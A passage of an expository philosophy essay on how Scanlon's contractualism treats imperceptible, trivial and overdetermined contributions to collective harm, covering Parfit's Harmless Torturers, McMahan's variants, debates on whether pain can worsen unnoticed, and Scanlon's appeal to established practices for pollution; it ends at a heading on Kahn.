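# Tiny and Overdetermined Contributions to Serious Harm: What Contractualism Can Say

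## How contractualism judges acts, and why small contributions are a problem for it

Some of the worst harms people do come from very many acts that each make little or no difference. Exhaust from several million cars makes people ill, though no one car emits enough to do so. Other harms would have happened without any given contributor. A firing squad, for example, kills its prisoner even if any one member doesn't shoot. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what, if anything, is wrong with each act in these cases. The standard example comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose Harmless Torturers each increase the pain of many victims too slightly for any of them to feel.

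Every moral theory has to deal with these cases, but they are especially awkward for contractualism, the theory of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In contractualism, whether an act is wrong depends on the objections that individuals could raise, each on their own behalf, and no individual seems to have a strong objection to any one of these acts considered on its own.

### Scanlon's formula

Scanlon first proposed the theory in a 1982 article and developed it in the book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles which "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The agreement is hypothetical, so a person too meek to protest at bad treatment could still reasonably reject a principle that allows it.

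Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, describes a contractualist principle as a claim that certain considerations are sufficient, or even conclusive, reason for acting in a certain way under certain conditions. Such a principle is looser than a rule such as "never lie", and many principles hold only "normally" and leave the exceptions to judgment.

Suppose Ruth promises her neighbour Tom a lift to the station at six in the morning, but when the time comes she decides she would rather sleep, and Tom misses his train. To find out whether Ruth acted wrongly, a contractualist compares a principle that lets people break such promises when they would rather stay in bed with one that forbids it. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* describes the procedure as first imagining the general acceptance of each principle, meaning that most people accept it and act on it, and then looking at the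 lives that people in different positions would lead as a result. Anything that makes such a life less worth choosing is a burden, which gives the person who bears it a complaint against the principle that produced it.

Under the permissive principle, people in Tom's position miss trains and, more seriously, nobody can count on a promised lift. Under the strict principle, people in Ruth's position lose some sleep, and they can avoid even that by not promising, as Scanlon points out about promises in general. Tom's complaint is clearly stronger, so he could reasonably reject the permissive principle, and Ruth acted wrongly. If she had missed the appointment because she was driving an injured child to hospital, she would not have acted wrongly, because someone in the child's position could reject a principle that made no exception for emergencies.

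For Scanlon, what a person can "reasonably" do is what they have sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations, so the word has less moral content than it may seem to. The considerations that count are personal reasons, which people have because of how living under a principle would affect their lives. These effects obviously include pain and early death, but also losing control over one's own body and being unable to rely on what others say. A person can even object to the way a principle assigns a burden, for instance by race, when a random draw would have imposed the same burden on someone else. The reasons are also generic, meaning that they depend on what people in a given position commonly have reason to want, so Tom's unusual fear of buses does not count.

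Tom cannot reject the permissive principle on the ground that breaking the promise is wrong, because the comparison has to establish wrongness, and Suikkanen notes that the account would otherwise be circular. This restriction matters a great deal for shared harms. Someone who breathes dirty air may feel sure that each polluter does wrong, but a contractualist does not count that conviction alone as a complaint, because a complaint has to rest on something in the person's own life.

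### Two restrictions on complaints

In *Improving Scanlon’s Contractualism*, Parfit argues against two limits that Scanlon placed on the grounds for rejecting a principle.

The impersonalist restriction excludes appeals to the goodness or badness of outcomes in themselves. Scanlon does not deny that outcomes can be bad in this way. He holds that people have reason to prevent the pain of animals, and that ignoring this reason is a moral fault. But he meant his formula to cover only the part of morality concerned with what people owe to each other. A ground for rejecting a principle therefore has to correspond to some form of concern that one person owes another, and the claim that the world would be worse does not.

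Under the individualist restriction, an objection to a principle may appeal only to what the principle implies for single people, not to a group's combined losses. Scanlon adopts the restriction partly because his theory starts from the idea that conduct should be justifiable to each person, and partly because he wants an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. In his best-known illustration, a worker named Jones lies injured in the transmitter room of a television station, in severe pain that will last an hour. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. With enough viewers, the sum of their small disappointments exceeds Jones's pain, and a utilitarian has to leave him there. Scanlon replied that no individual suffers that sum. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints,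 and Risk*, connects this with an older charge against utilitarianism, that it treats everyone's benefits and burdens as though they belonged to a single being and so ignores the separateness of persons.

The restriction leads naturally to pairwise comparison, which Scanlon calls the strictly bilateral interpretation. It compares the strongest complaint that any one person has against one principle with the strongest that any one person has against the alternative, and disregards all other complaints, however many there are. Jones's hour of agony is compared with one viewer's missed quarter of an hour, so Jones has the stronger complaint. Scanlon softened this view in the 1998 book by letting numbers break ties between equal complaints, and he has since given up pairwise comparison altogether. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes him remarking in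 2002 that his pages on this part of the theory were those that had seemed to him "least satisfactory".

Parfit illustrated why with an example in which Jack and a great many other people are 25 and will all die at 30. Doctors can either treat Jack alone, so that he lives to 70, or give everyone, including Jack, five more years. Jack has far more at stake than any other single person, so pairwise comparison favours treating him alone, even against a million others. Parfit called that clearly false, and it is hard to disagree. But five years of life is a serious loss for each person, so someone can agree with Parfit about Jack and still think that no number of annoyed football fans should outweigh Jones.

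Pairwise comparison weighs complaints. Whether a person has a complaint at all is a separate question, and a person-affecting view is often part of the answer. On such a view, conduct wrongs someone only if it is in some way worse for a particular person. Katz describes the narrow form of this view as judging an act by how it harmed or wronged an identifiable individual, who therefore has a personal complaint against whoever did it.

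The condition can leave no one able to complain of a harmful choice. Parfit imagines a community that picks an energy policy that is somewhat better for its own members but makes the quality of life much worse more than a century later. The choice of policy also affects who meets whom and when children are conceived, so the people alive by then would never have existed under the better policy. Their lives are worth living, so although the policy has made the later world worse, it has not been worse for anyone in it. Parfit concluded that Scanlon should drop the impersonalist restriction and let people object that a policy makes things go much worse. The same problem arises for people alive today whenever they would have suffered the harm anyway.

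### Imperceptible, trivial and overdetermined contributions

Discussions of collective harm often conflate contributions that differ in ways that matter to a contractualist. An imperceptible effect is a change in someone's condition too small for that person to notice. A trivial effect is one that the person can notice or measure but that matters very little, such as the loss of a few cents. Both terms describe the size of one act's effect on one person. A harm of any size, even a death, can be overdetermined, which means that it would still have occurred if any one of the contributing acts had not been done.

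A case from Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) helps distinguish tiny contributions from overdetermined ones. Wounded men lie in a desert, suffering from thirst. Many helpers each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will carry the water to the men to be shared equally. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man one more drop, a benefit that is trivial or even imperceptible. Once the cart is full, adding another pint makes a pint spill, so the men drink the same amount as they would have without it.

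In the same draft Parfit gives a test for sorting such cases. When a group could have brought about a better outcome if enough of its members had acted differently, he asks what would have happened if only one of them had. The outcome might have been better, as when one more helper adds a pint to a half-empty cart. It might have been the same, as with the full cart, or with one voter who stays at home when the result is not close. Or it might have been worse, as when one factory owner pays for a filter but saves no fish, because everyone else goes on poisoning a lake that is already dead. Parfit pictured the three situations as places on a map where higher ground means a better outcome. In the first, a person stands on a slope; in the second, in a flat valley; and in the third, on top of a hill that is lower than the summit the group could have reached together.

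Trivial effects belong on the slope, because each act makes things a little worse for somebody. Imperceptible effects are harder to classify. Parfit believed that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which would put imperceptible effects on the slope too. Many people think that a pain nobody can feel is no pain at all. On their view, no single act makes a difference, so the case is one of overdetermination. Parfit saw that his argument would be less controversial if it used small losses of money or time, which nobody doubts are real. The same activity can also move from slope to valley as it grows. Early contributions may each do equal harm, later ones less, and those beyond some threshold none.

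Parfit wrote the draft in defence of act consequentialism, on which an act is right if it produces the best outcome available. A consequentialist can easily account for trivial effects by adding them up. For example, ten thousand drivers might use the same junction, and once a week each of them blocks it to save ten minutes, delaying every other driver by one second each time. Blocking the junction once saves one driver ten minutes but delays the others by a total of about two and three-quarter hours, so a consequentialist concludes that it is wrong.

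Adding up different people's losses in this way is interpersonal aggregation, which the individualist restriction forbids. If we consider one blockage at a time and compare complaints pairwise, the driver who would have to give up ten minutes has a stronger complaint than anyone who loses a second. Overdetermined harms are an even bigger problem for contractualism, because no single act leaves the victim even slightly worse off. Parfit proposed that, for moral purposes, "harm" should mean making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, and in that sense a person who contributes to an overdetermined harm harms nobody.

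### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty can be put as a conflict between three claims, each of which has something to be said for it:

1. Each of the contributing acts is wrong.
2. An act is wrong only if someone has a sufficient complaint about it.
3. No one has a sufficient complaint about any single one of the acts.

If each act is wrong, and wrongness requires a sufficient complaint, then somebody must have a sufficient complaint about each act, which contradicts the last claim. At least one of the three claims must be false or mean something other than it first appears to.

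Scanlon's main answer, which he applies to polluted air and water, is that an act's wrongness can depend on complaints about a principle that permits everyone to act that way, not only on complaints about the single act. Suikkanen imagines something mildly amusing to do to others that is trivially harmful to suffer once but seriously harmful to suffer repeatedly. Under a permissive principle, the small harms add up within one person's life. This is intrapersonal aggregation, which no restriction forbids. The ten thousand drivers are in the same position. If all of them may block the junction, each gains ten minutes a week and loses about two and three-quarter hours, so any of them can reject the permission. This works because the lost seconds fall on the same people every time. When they fall on different people, once each, no one bears the total, and a contractualist has to reconsider either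 what makes a complaint sufficient or whether complaints may be pooled.

Pooling gives up the requirement that some individual have a sufficient complaint. Parfit recommends it when he asks Scanlon to drop the individualist restriction and let each person speak for a group. In his 1988 draft, Parfit does without the requirement altogether, claiming that each Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because of the suffering he adds across all the victims, whether or not any one victim could complain of him.

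Others dispute the claim that nobody has a sufficient complaint about a single act. They argue that one more contribution might cross a threshold and set off a large harm, and that people can object to being exposed to that risk. This reply is common in discussions of carbon emissions, but it doesn't apply when everyone knows that the threshold has already been far exceeded.

That leaves the claim that each act is wrong. Scanlon now qualifies it where a protective norm is needed but does not yet exist. He argues that the wrong is then at least partly a failure to help establish the norm, and that behaving well in private does not make up for this failure. Parfit went further about two men who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed. He held that they act wrongly together but that, judged by what actually happened, neither acts wrongly individually. This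 fits the facts about what each shot changed, but it is in tension with Parfit's insistence, in the same draft, that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame. He therefore needed a second sense of "wrong", tied to what each man had reason to believe when he fired.

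## The Harmless Torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) introduces the Harmless Torturers with a simpler case, the Bad Old Days. Each of a thousand torturers has his own victim, who is already in mild pain when the day starts. Each torturer turns the dial on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but after the thousandth he is in severe pain.

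Nobody doubts that these torturers act wrongly. Yet some people believe that an act can't be wrong because of its effects on others if nobody could ever notice those effects. They would have to conclude that no turn of a dial is wrong, and so that the torturers never act wrongly, which Parfit calls absurd. The obvious reply is that each man's thousand turns together torture someone.

The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button once, which turns the dial on all thousand machines by one step. When everyone has pressed, each dial is where it used to be at the end of the day. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse.

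The case is easier to follow as a table with a row for each torturer and a column for each victim. Each cell shows how many steps that torturer turns that victim's dial.

| | Victim 1 | Victim 2 | … | Victim 1,000 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturer 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1,000 |
| Torturer 2 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1,000 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Torturer 1,000 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 | 1,000 |
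| Column total | 1,000 | 1,000 | … | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each row shows what one torturer does to all the victims, and each column shows what one victim suffers from all the torturers. A table for the Bad Old Days would have the same totals, but each row would contain a single 1,000, for the torturer's own victim, and 999 zeros. The row total and the column total would then count the same thousand steps, so there would be no need to ask which of them made the torturer's conduct wrong. That question does arise for the Harmless Torturers, because the thousand steps in a row are spread across a thousand victims, while the thousand steps in a column come from a thousand torturers.

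### Parfit's two explanations and his change of mind

Parfit held that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days. Parfit considered two explanations. One is that each torturer makes a thousand people suffer slightly more, and these increases add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. This explanation works only if pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing.

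On the other explanation, each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group who together inflict great suffering, even if he makes no difference himself. The principle Parfit wrote for this purpose applies when the members of a group would make people suffer if enough of them acted in a certain way, and would make those people suffer most if all of them did. Each member must also know this and believe that enough of the others will act.

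To choose between the explanations, Parfit imagined a morning when only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain, from natural causes, as five hundred steps would produce. The Single Torturer presses his button, knowing that this will affect each victim as the five hundred and first step would on an ordinary day. His row in the table is the same as on an ordinary day. If he does nothing wrong, the row total can't be what makes it wrong for the others to press. Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, so in 1984 he recommended the group explanation as the less controversial one.

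Parfit soon moved away from appealing to what groups do together. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, compares the first printing of the book with the 1987 reprint, in which Parfit says outright that the Single Torturer acts wrongly. Parfit asks there how it can matter morally whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with Nature. He now prefers to appeal to single acts, though he still allows that talk of groups might be less controversial. His book had listed ignoring what people do together as one of several mistakes in moral mathematics, but in the unfinished draft of 1988 he reverses his position completely. "I now believe that the mistake was mine", he writes, because we never need to appeal to the effects of what groups do.

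The draft has a new version of the lone torturer, meant to keep disapproval of his profession from affecting our judgment of the case. A torturer's innocent nephew is visiting from the country, and his uncle offers him a turn on the machine. The staff are on holiday, but pressing the button will have the same effect on each victim as on a working day. Many people think that the nephew may press it. Parfit then supposes that the machines are already half primed, as they would be if half the torturers had pressed, and that the uncle blames a short circuit caused by lightning. The nephew acts alone if this explanation is true, and along with other torturers if his uncle is lying. The victims feel the same in either case, and Parfit thought the objection to pressing was the same too. Similarly, he thought that a helper who finds water already in the cart in the desert has the same reason to add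 a pint whether that water came from other helpers or from the rain.

Parfit also came to think that the group explanation relied on the other one. To apply the group explanation, we have to know who is in the group, and we can't always tell from what people do, because some who act in the same way as the rest have no effect. We have to count only those whose acts have real, if imperceptible, effects, which requires looking at single acts. We also have to know how strong each member's reason is. Dividing the total harm equally gives the right answer only when each act adds the same amount. Otherwise, we have to ask what each act added.

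The group principle faces a further difficulty, which *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) credits to Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka. The principle requires that the victims suffer most if everyone presses. But if one press makes no difference, they would suffer just as much if one torturer did not press. Parfit knew of this objection in 1984 and replied that the principle needed a complicated qualification, which he left out.

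### Glover Pairs

In the same draft, Parfit generalises from the torturers to what he calls Glover Pairs, after the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, who had published a puzzle of this kind in 1975. The two cases in each pair have the same total effects, but in one each agent has a large effect on one person, while in the other each agent has a small effect on each of many people. The Bad Old Days and the Harmless Torturers are one such pair. Another pairs a case in which helpers each carry a pint of water to one wounded man with a case in which they pour their pints into the shared cart.

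According to Parfit, the reasons for or against acting are equally strong in both members of a pair. He allowed that blame can differ, since inflicting concentrated harm may take more brutality. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet shows a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, although his act is no worse. Similarly, a new recruit who would have refused orders in the Bad Old Days might press the button.

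He thought that our feelings mislead us about dispersed effects. Some donors, for example, would sooner sponsor one child than give to Oxfam, even though sponsorship wastes more money on administration, because they want to make a significant difference to at least one person. His remedy was to imagine the other member of the pair, so someone who puts off repairing a car's exhaust purifier should picture imposing the same total pollution on one person. He also thought the group explanation could serve as a psychological aid, by reminding people who find it hard to take their own exhaust seriously that they and the other drivers are together doing great harm.

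### What a contractualist can and cannot add up

Parfit's preferred explanation adds up the small increases in pain that one torturer causes across a thousand victims. The individualist restriction forbids this, because a different person suffers each increase, so no one can complain of all of them.

If a contractualist considers one press at a time, each victim can complain of at most one step, and perhaps not even of that if nobody can feel it. As with the driver at the junction, pairwise comparison then permits the torturer to press whenever holding back would noticeably inconvenience him, for example by causing an argument with his supervisor. Even if holding back would not burden him at all, one unnoticeable step does not explain why pressing the button should be as wrong as torturing a man.

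Adding up a column, by contrast, is intrapersonal aggregation, because all its steps fall within one life. Each of the thousand victims therefore has the complaint of someone under torture. But other people cause 999 of the thousand steps, so a contractualist needs a further argument to connect the whole complaint to each torturer. Scanlon's argument considers the principle that permits everyone to press their button.

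The equivalence of Glover Pairs threatens contractualism less than it may seem to. Parfit considers the common view that no number of minor benefits to many people can outweigh great burdens on a few. He replies that this is often better understood as a view about how fairly an outcome distributes burdens, and that the final distribution can be the same in both members of a pair. Reorganising the torture leaves each victim's total suffering unchanged. Someone who rejects all interpersonal aggregation can therefore agree with Parfit that the victims have as much to object to under the new system as under the old, but reject his reason for saying so.

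McMahan gives an independent reason to doubt that the total pain each torturer causes explains why he acts wrongly. He sets aside the puzzle about perception by supposing that each shock causes a barely noticeable pain lasting eight hours. He then imagines a thousand "Inflictors" who each shock a thousand victims once. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel one faint pain. Each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, so if that total determined how wrong an act was, the two would act equally wrongly. McMahan finds it hard to believe that an Inflictor acts as wrongly as a Harmless Torturer, even if each Inflictor has five thousand victims and so causes five times as much pain.

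He adds an intermediate group, the Contributors, who each give two simultaneous shocks to 500 people. Each of the 2,000 victims receives shocks from 250 Contributors.

| Case | What each agent inflicts | Row total | Column total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Old Days | 1,000 steps on one person | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless Torturers | 1 step on each of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Contributors | 2 steps on each of 500 people | 1,000 | 500 |
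| Inflictors | 1 step on each of 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1 |

The row total is the same in every case, and McMahan's judgements vary with the column total. He thinks that the Inflictors act much less wrongly than the Harmless Torturers and, more tentatively, that the Contributors act at least slightly less wrongly than the Torturers. He concludes that the seriousness of the wrong depends partly on how badly off the act's victims are, counting what they suffer from other sources. A small extra pain matters more to someone already in agony. Like Parfit, he does not think the source of the rest of the agony matters. Someone who adds one shock to the pain of 999 insect bites acts as wrongly as someone who adds it to the pain of 999 other shocks.

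This should appeal to a contractualist, since each victim can object on her own behalf that the torturer made her agony worse. But a small added pain gives her only a small complaint, even if she is already in agony. McMahan also counts the number of victims, which a contractualist who keeps the individualist restriction can't do.

### Can pain get worse without anyone noticing?

If an unnoticeable step makes no victim worse off, then none of Parfit's thousand victims has even a small complaint about the effect of a single press. Much of the literature on the Harmless Torturers is about whether such a step does make a victim worse off.

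In *Is It Impossible to Relieve Suffering?*, Almeida and Bernstein illustrate the puzzle with a machine that causes one victim three increments of pain, a second six, and a third nine. The difference between three and six is imperceptible, as is the difference between six and nine, but the victim at nine is noticeably worse off than the victim at three.

With a thousand steps, the puzzle becomes an argument with two premises. The first is that pain can't get worse unless the sufferer could notice the change. If so, the pain at step 0 is at least as bad as the pain at step 1, the pain at step 1 is at least as bad as the pain at step 2, and so on. The second premise is that "at least as bad as" is transitive, meaning that if one pain is at least as bad as a second, and the second is at least as bad as a third, then the first is at least as bad as the third. It follows that the pain at step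 0 is at least as bad as the pain at step 1,000, so the torture has not made anything worse.

Parfit, who applied this argument to the water cart case, rejected the assumption about noticing. He held that a pain is worse, in the sense that matters morally, if the sufferer minds it more or wants it to stop more strongly. People make very small mistakes in reporting their other experiences, and he saw no reason why they shouldn't make them about pain. He added that someone who gives up transitivity instead must reach a similar conclusion about the torturers. On that view, the thousand presses together make the pain much worse although none of them does so alone, and a press can be wrong because it is one of that set.

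Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends Parfit by distinguishing how a pain feels from what the sufferer believes about it. We compare pains using memory, which does not preserve every detail, so a pain can feel slightly worse although the sufferer can't tell. Chappell argues that this must happen between at least one pair of neighbouring settings on the dial. The first and last settings clearly feel different, but if each felt exactly the same as the next, they would all feel exactly the same, because identity is transitive. Chappell credits Shelly Kagan with this argument and finds a similar one in Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence*. Their argument concerns Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a variant in which one person's own choices add up to the pain.

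Chappell then calculates that each press can be expected to cause as much pain as fully torturing one person, because the average step adds a thousandth of the agony and a press moves a thousand dials. This depends on more than the argument from identity, which shows that at least one step makes a difference, but not that all of them do. When all the others are certain to press, one torturer's press takes each dial from 999 to 1,000, and that step may change nothing. The average is still a sensible guide for a torturer who has no idea which steps matter, and it is exact if every step adds the same amount, as Parfit stipulated in 1988. But multiplying by a thousand victims again adds together harms to different people.

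Kagan's own version relies on what the victim would report. If we ask at every step whether the victim is in pain, the answer has to change from no to yes at some point, and Kagan infers that the state at that point must feel different from the one before. Spiekermann denies that this follows, because the victim could correctly say both that the latest step feels just like the previous one and that it now hurts. A series of colour patches can run from green to orange although nobody can distinguish any patch from its neighbour, so "feels just like" may not be transitive. This is a good reply to the argument from reports but a weaker one to Chappell's argument, because identity is transitive even if "feels just like" is not. To resist Chappell's argument, Spiekermann would have to deny that each setting of the dial has a definite feel.

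Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, found a way around the question of what victims can report. He considers one victim and a machine with levels from 0, which causes no discomfort, to 1,000, which causes horrible discomfort. Suppose that a fair draw picks a number from 1 to 1,000, and compare two lotteries based on it:

- In the first, the victim gets the level drawn, so the possible levels are 1, 2, …, 1,000.
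- In the second, the victim gets one level less, so the possible levels are 0, 1, …, 999.

If no level is worse than the one below it, then whichever number comes up, the victim is no worse off with the first lottery than with the second. But both lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. The only difference is that the first has a one-in-a-thousand chance of horrible discomfort and the second has a one-in-a-thousand chance of none, so the first is clearly worse. Therefore, either some level is worse than the one below it, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to leave the victim worse off. In either case, a torturer can't argue that his press was permissible because it was bound to make no difference.

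Elga lists John Broome among several philosophers who had already attacked the claim that no step is worse. In *Against Denialism* (2019), Broome argues that even one person's greenhouse gas emissions certainly do expected harm, meaning harm weighted by its probability. Others doubt that there is always a step that makes the outcome worse. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that some collective problems have no such step because they involve parity. Two outcomes are on a par when they can be compared but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. If neighbouring levels of pain were on a par, no step would be worse than the one before it, but the thousandth could still be much worse than the first. Elga's argument would then count against the principle that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off.

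Elga's argument concerns only one victim, so a contractualist can accept it without adding up different people's losses. The victim may be able to object that this press might have mattered, but her objection is weak if the chance is small or the step itself is slight.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, argues that pain is the wrong model for harm. Typical imperceptible harms include painless exposure to a dangerous chemical, which instruments can often detect even though the victim can't. She is willing to say that pain never gets worse unnoticed, but she holds that a press that causes no pain can still harm the victim by moving him closer to the threshold at which pain begins, and so raising his risk. Epidemiologists already reason this way about radiation, and she cites an estimate of about 0.0002 cancers per rad, a unit of dose.

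This suits radiation better than the torturers. On the estimate she cites, each dose carries some risk of cancer even if no further dose follows, whereas being one step closer to a pain threshold is dangerous only if someone might press again. Once everyone knows exactly how many torturers will press, that uncertainty is gone, so a press that changes nothing the victim feels has not raised the risk of pain.

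Spiekermann proposes looking at small sets of presses. Suppose that a victim always notices two extra presses but never one. Each press then belongs to many pairs that would make a noticeable difference. Spiekermann holds that it is wrong to press if there is some chance that the other press in such a pair will happen and some chance that it won't. When 999 torturers have already pressed, their conduct is settled, so it is permissible for the last one to press too. He finds this intuitively right and accepts that the Single Torturer does no wrong either, which is the opposite of Parfit's verdict on the nephew.

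On this proposal, though, a torturer's excuse gets better as his colleagues become more reliable. If each torturer could be certain that all the others would press, none of them would act wrongly. That is hard to accept, given that the victims would be certain to suffer.

### How much force the victims' defenders may use

All sides agree that a thousand steps together cause agony, whatever they think about the effect of a single step. McMahan asks what a third party may do to prevent the agony, and his answers depend on how many torturers the third party can stop.

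McMahan assumes that a defender may kill a torturer from the Bad Old Days to save his victim. At the other extreme, it would be disproportionate to make an Inflictor suffer even a hundred faint pains at once to stop her from causing a thousand such pains in a thousand people. For the Harmless Torturers, the answer depends on the circumstances. If a defender can stop only one of them, McMahan thinks it might be proportionate to break his wrists but not to kill him, because the victims would remain in agony. If the only choice is between killing all thousand and killing none, he thinks the defender may kill them all. Otherwise the old torturers could make themselves safe from lethal defence by reprogramming their buttons. And if someone has already disabled 999 of them, the last is only an Inflictor, and the defender may do very little to him.

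McMahan then reduces the number of victims to one. A thousand people each give this person one shock, and the victim suffers eight hours of agony. He thinks it would be wrong to kill any of them, because killing them all would take away 30,000 to 50,000 years of good life to spare one person those eight hours. He accepts the awkward result that people who would each have been willing to torture the victim alone can escape lethal defence by dividing the torture among themselves. Helen Frowe's theory of defensive killing, as he reads it, implies instead that all of them are liable to be killed if they collaborate.

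Pairwise comparison can't support both of McMahan's judgements about killing all or none. Whether there are a thousand victims or one, the strongest complaints are a culpable torturer's death on one side and an innocent victim's agony on the other. Anyone who would kill the thousand torturers to save a thousand people, but not to save one, is counting the people on each side.

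## Polluted air and water: judging the principle instead of the single act

Ordinary pollution is a better test of Scanlon's answer than torture, because polluters usually have respectable reasons for what they do. In a passage from *On What Matters* (2011) that Scanlon quotes, Parfit considers acts that add a little to the pollution of air, food or water. One such act might cost each of many people less than ten cents, or shorten each of their lives by less than a minute. A million such acts could cost each person almost $100,000, or shorten each life by nearly two years, even though any one of them may seem not to matter. The loss from each act is trivial rather than imperceptible, so the dispute about unnoticed pain doesn't arise.

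### How small costs build up on one person

Suppose that carrying an old can of paint to a depot takes five units of trouble, and that pouring it into the river does one unit of harm to each person who drinks from the river. If we compare complaints about this one can, the person who would have to carry it has the stronger complaint, by five units to one, so pouring it into the river is permissible.

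The standard contractualist answer is that a principle allowing one person to pour for convenience also allows everyone else in that position to pour. If a thousand people accept the principle and each pours one can, every drinker loses a thousand units. Under a principle that forbids pouring, each of those thousand people loses only five units. A drinker's complaint against the permission is two hundred times as strong as a pourer's complaint against the ban, so a drinker can reasonably reject the permission, and everyone who pours acts wrongly.

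Scanlon counts the agents' losses in the same way. Giving something up for others once may not matter much, but a principle that required it repeatedly could seriously affect someone's life. The table shows how the comparison depends on who does the pouring.

| Cans poured | Each drinker's loss under a permission | Each pourer's loss under a ban | Stronger complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Pourer |
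| 1,000 (one each by 1,000 people) | 1,000 | 5 | Drinker |
| 1,000 (all by one person) | 1,000 | 5,000 | Pourer |
| 1,000,000 (1,000 each by 1,000 people) | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | Drinker |

Someone who pours a thousand cans harms each drinker as much as a thousand people who pour one each. But he would lose five thousand units under a ban, so pairwise comparison still permits him to pour. The result depends on how many people pour, not how often, because each extra can per person increases the losses on both sides in proportion. Pouring a can benefits its owner five times as much as it harms any one drinker, so the drinkers have the stronger complaint once there are more than five pourers.

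This assumes that every can does the same harm. If the river could absorb the first hundred cans, more people would have to pour before the drinkers had the stronger complaint. It also assumes that the same people bear every loss, as the drivers at the junction do.

The agents' accumulated losses can also support a complaint of their own. Scanlon adapts Peter Singer's case of a child drowning in a pond, imagining someone who often walks past a pond where children play unsupervised. A duty to rescue could become very burdensome for this person, particularly if other passers-by don't do their part. Scanlon sets aside when the burden is great enough to end the duty. Even if it never is, he argues, the walker can object to a principle that lets everyone else do nothing about the pond. He writes that "compliance and non-compliance are not the only alternatives", since the others could put up a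 fence, hire a lifeguard or agree that parents must not let small children play there alone.

### Scanlon's revision: breaking a norm that people need

In the same paper, which he presented at New York University in October 2025, Scanlon says he had overlooked that most cases of accumulated harm depend on conventions.

He explains this by comparing things that people want to be safe from. My reason to want you not to hit me or lie to me does not depend on how many other people accept principles against hitting and lying. Everyone also has reason to want some privacy, but a convention must settle which letters others may read and where they may look, and societies could reasonably settle this differently. Once such a convention exists, invading someone's privacy is wrong simply because it violates the convention, even if it does no other harm.

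Scanlon now thinks that pollution is more like privacy. He applies his Principle of Established Practices, which first appeared in his 1998 book. It covers situations in which people need some practice to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want. If such a practice is widely accepted, and is not unfair or unnecessarily burdensome, it is wrong to violate it. Scanlon defends this on contractualist grounds, arguing that everyone has reason to reject a principle permitting violations because everyone has reason to object to what the practice prevents.

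In a town where people generally carry their paint to the depot, then, a person who pours it into the river acts wrongly because he violates that norm. The thousand units that each drinker would otherwise lose now explain why the town needs the norm, rather than directly explaining why pouring one can is wrong, as they did in the standard answer. Because of its qualifications about fairness and burden, the Principle of Established Practices would not condemn the poorest residents for breaking a norm that made only them carry their paint to a distant depot.

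The revision also explains when it makes sense to ask "What if everybody did that?" Scanlon argues that the question presupposes that people are holding back because they recognise the harm that would follow if they didn't.

### What people owe each other before there is a norm

If everyone in the town pours paint into the river, there is no norm to violate. Scanlon holds that it is then wrong not to do one's part in getting a norm established. The wrong is "not, or not just", failing to do what such a norm would require.

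There are often several ways to prevent a harm. The town could open a depot, organise a weekly collection or give up oil paint. If nobody is following any of these schemes, Scanlon thinks silently adopting one is no better than doing nothing. He asks people to make at least some effort, for example by saying that the town needs a norm and that they are willing to comply with one. They might also comply in public, as an example to others and a sign of good faith. Contractualism requires people to help choose a norm, but it doesn't determine which one.

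His claim about silent compliance is convincing where a scheme works only if people join it together. For example, no one benefits if a single driver adopts the rule of keeping to the left. The claim is less convincing about paint, because someone who quietly keeps one can out of the river spares every drinker one unit. For cases with one obvious remedy, such as not polluting, Scanlon makes the weaker claim that private restraint is not enough. That seems right, because a resident who secretly carried her paint to a depot for thirty years while her neighbours poisoned the river would have left out something important.

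Scanlon describes this as an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty that doesn't specify exactly what a person must do or how much they must sacrifice. He compares it to the duty in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* to help bring about just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this doesn't require too great a sacrifice. In its most modest version, the duty requires only that a person give some weight to the reasons for getting needed norms accepted.

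But one more voice in favour of a depot may make as little difference as one more can of paint. Nefsky raises a general version of this problem in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. She imagines a group who have to push a car up a hill. One of them, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, he doesn't make the car go faster or the others' work easier. If his pushing doesn't help, Nefsky asks, how could it be his fair share of the job? The same question applies to a resident whose speech at a town meeting will change nobody's mind.

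Scanlon's modest version of the duty avoids this problem. It doesn't require pointless gestures, because a person can take the reasons for a norm seriously and still find nothing useful to do. But it may not require much else either. Someone who gives the matter a moment's honest thought each year and then keeps polluting has still given those reasons some weight.

### Kahn's duties to organise and to hold back

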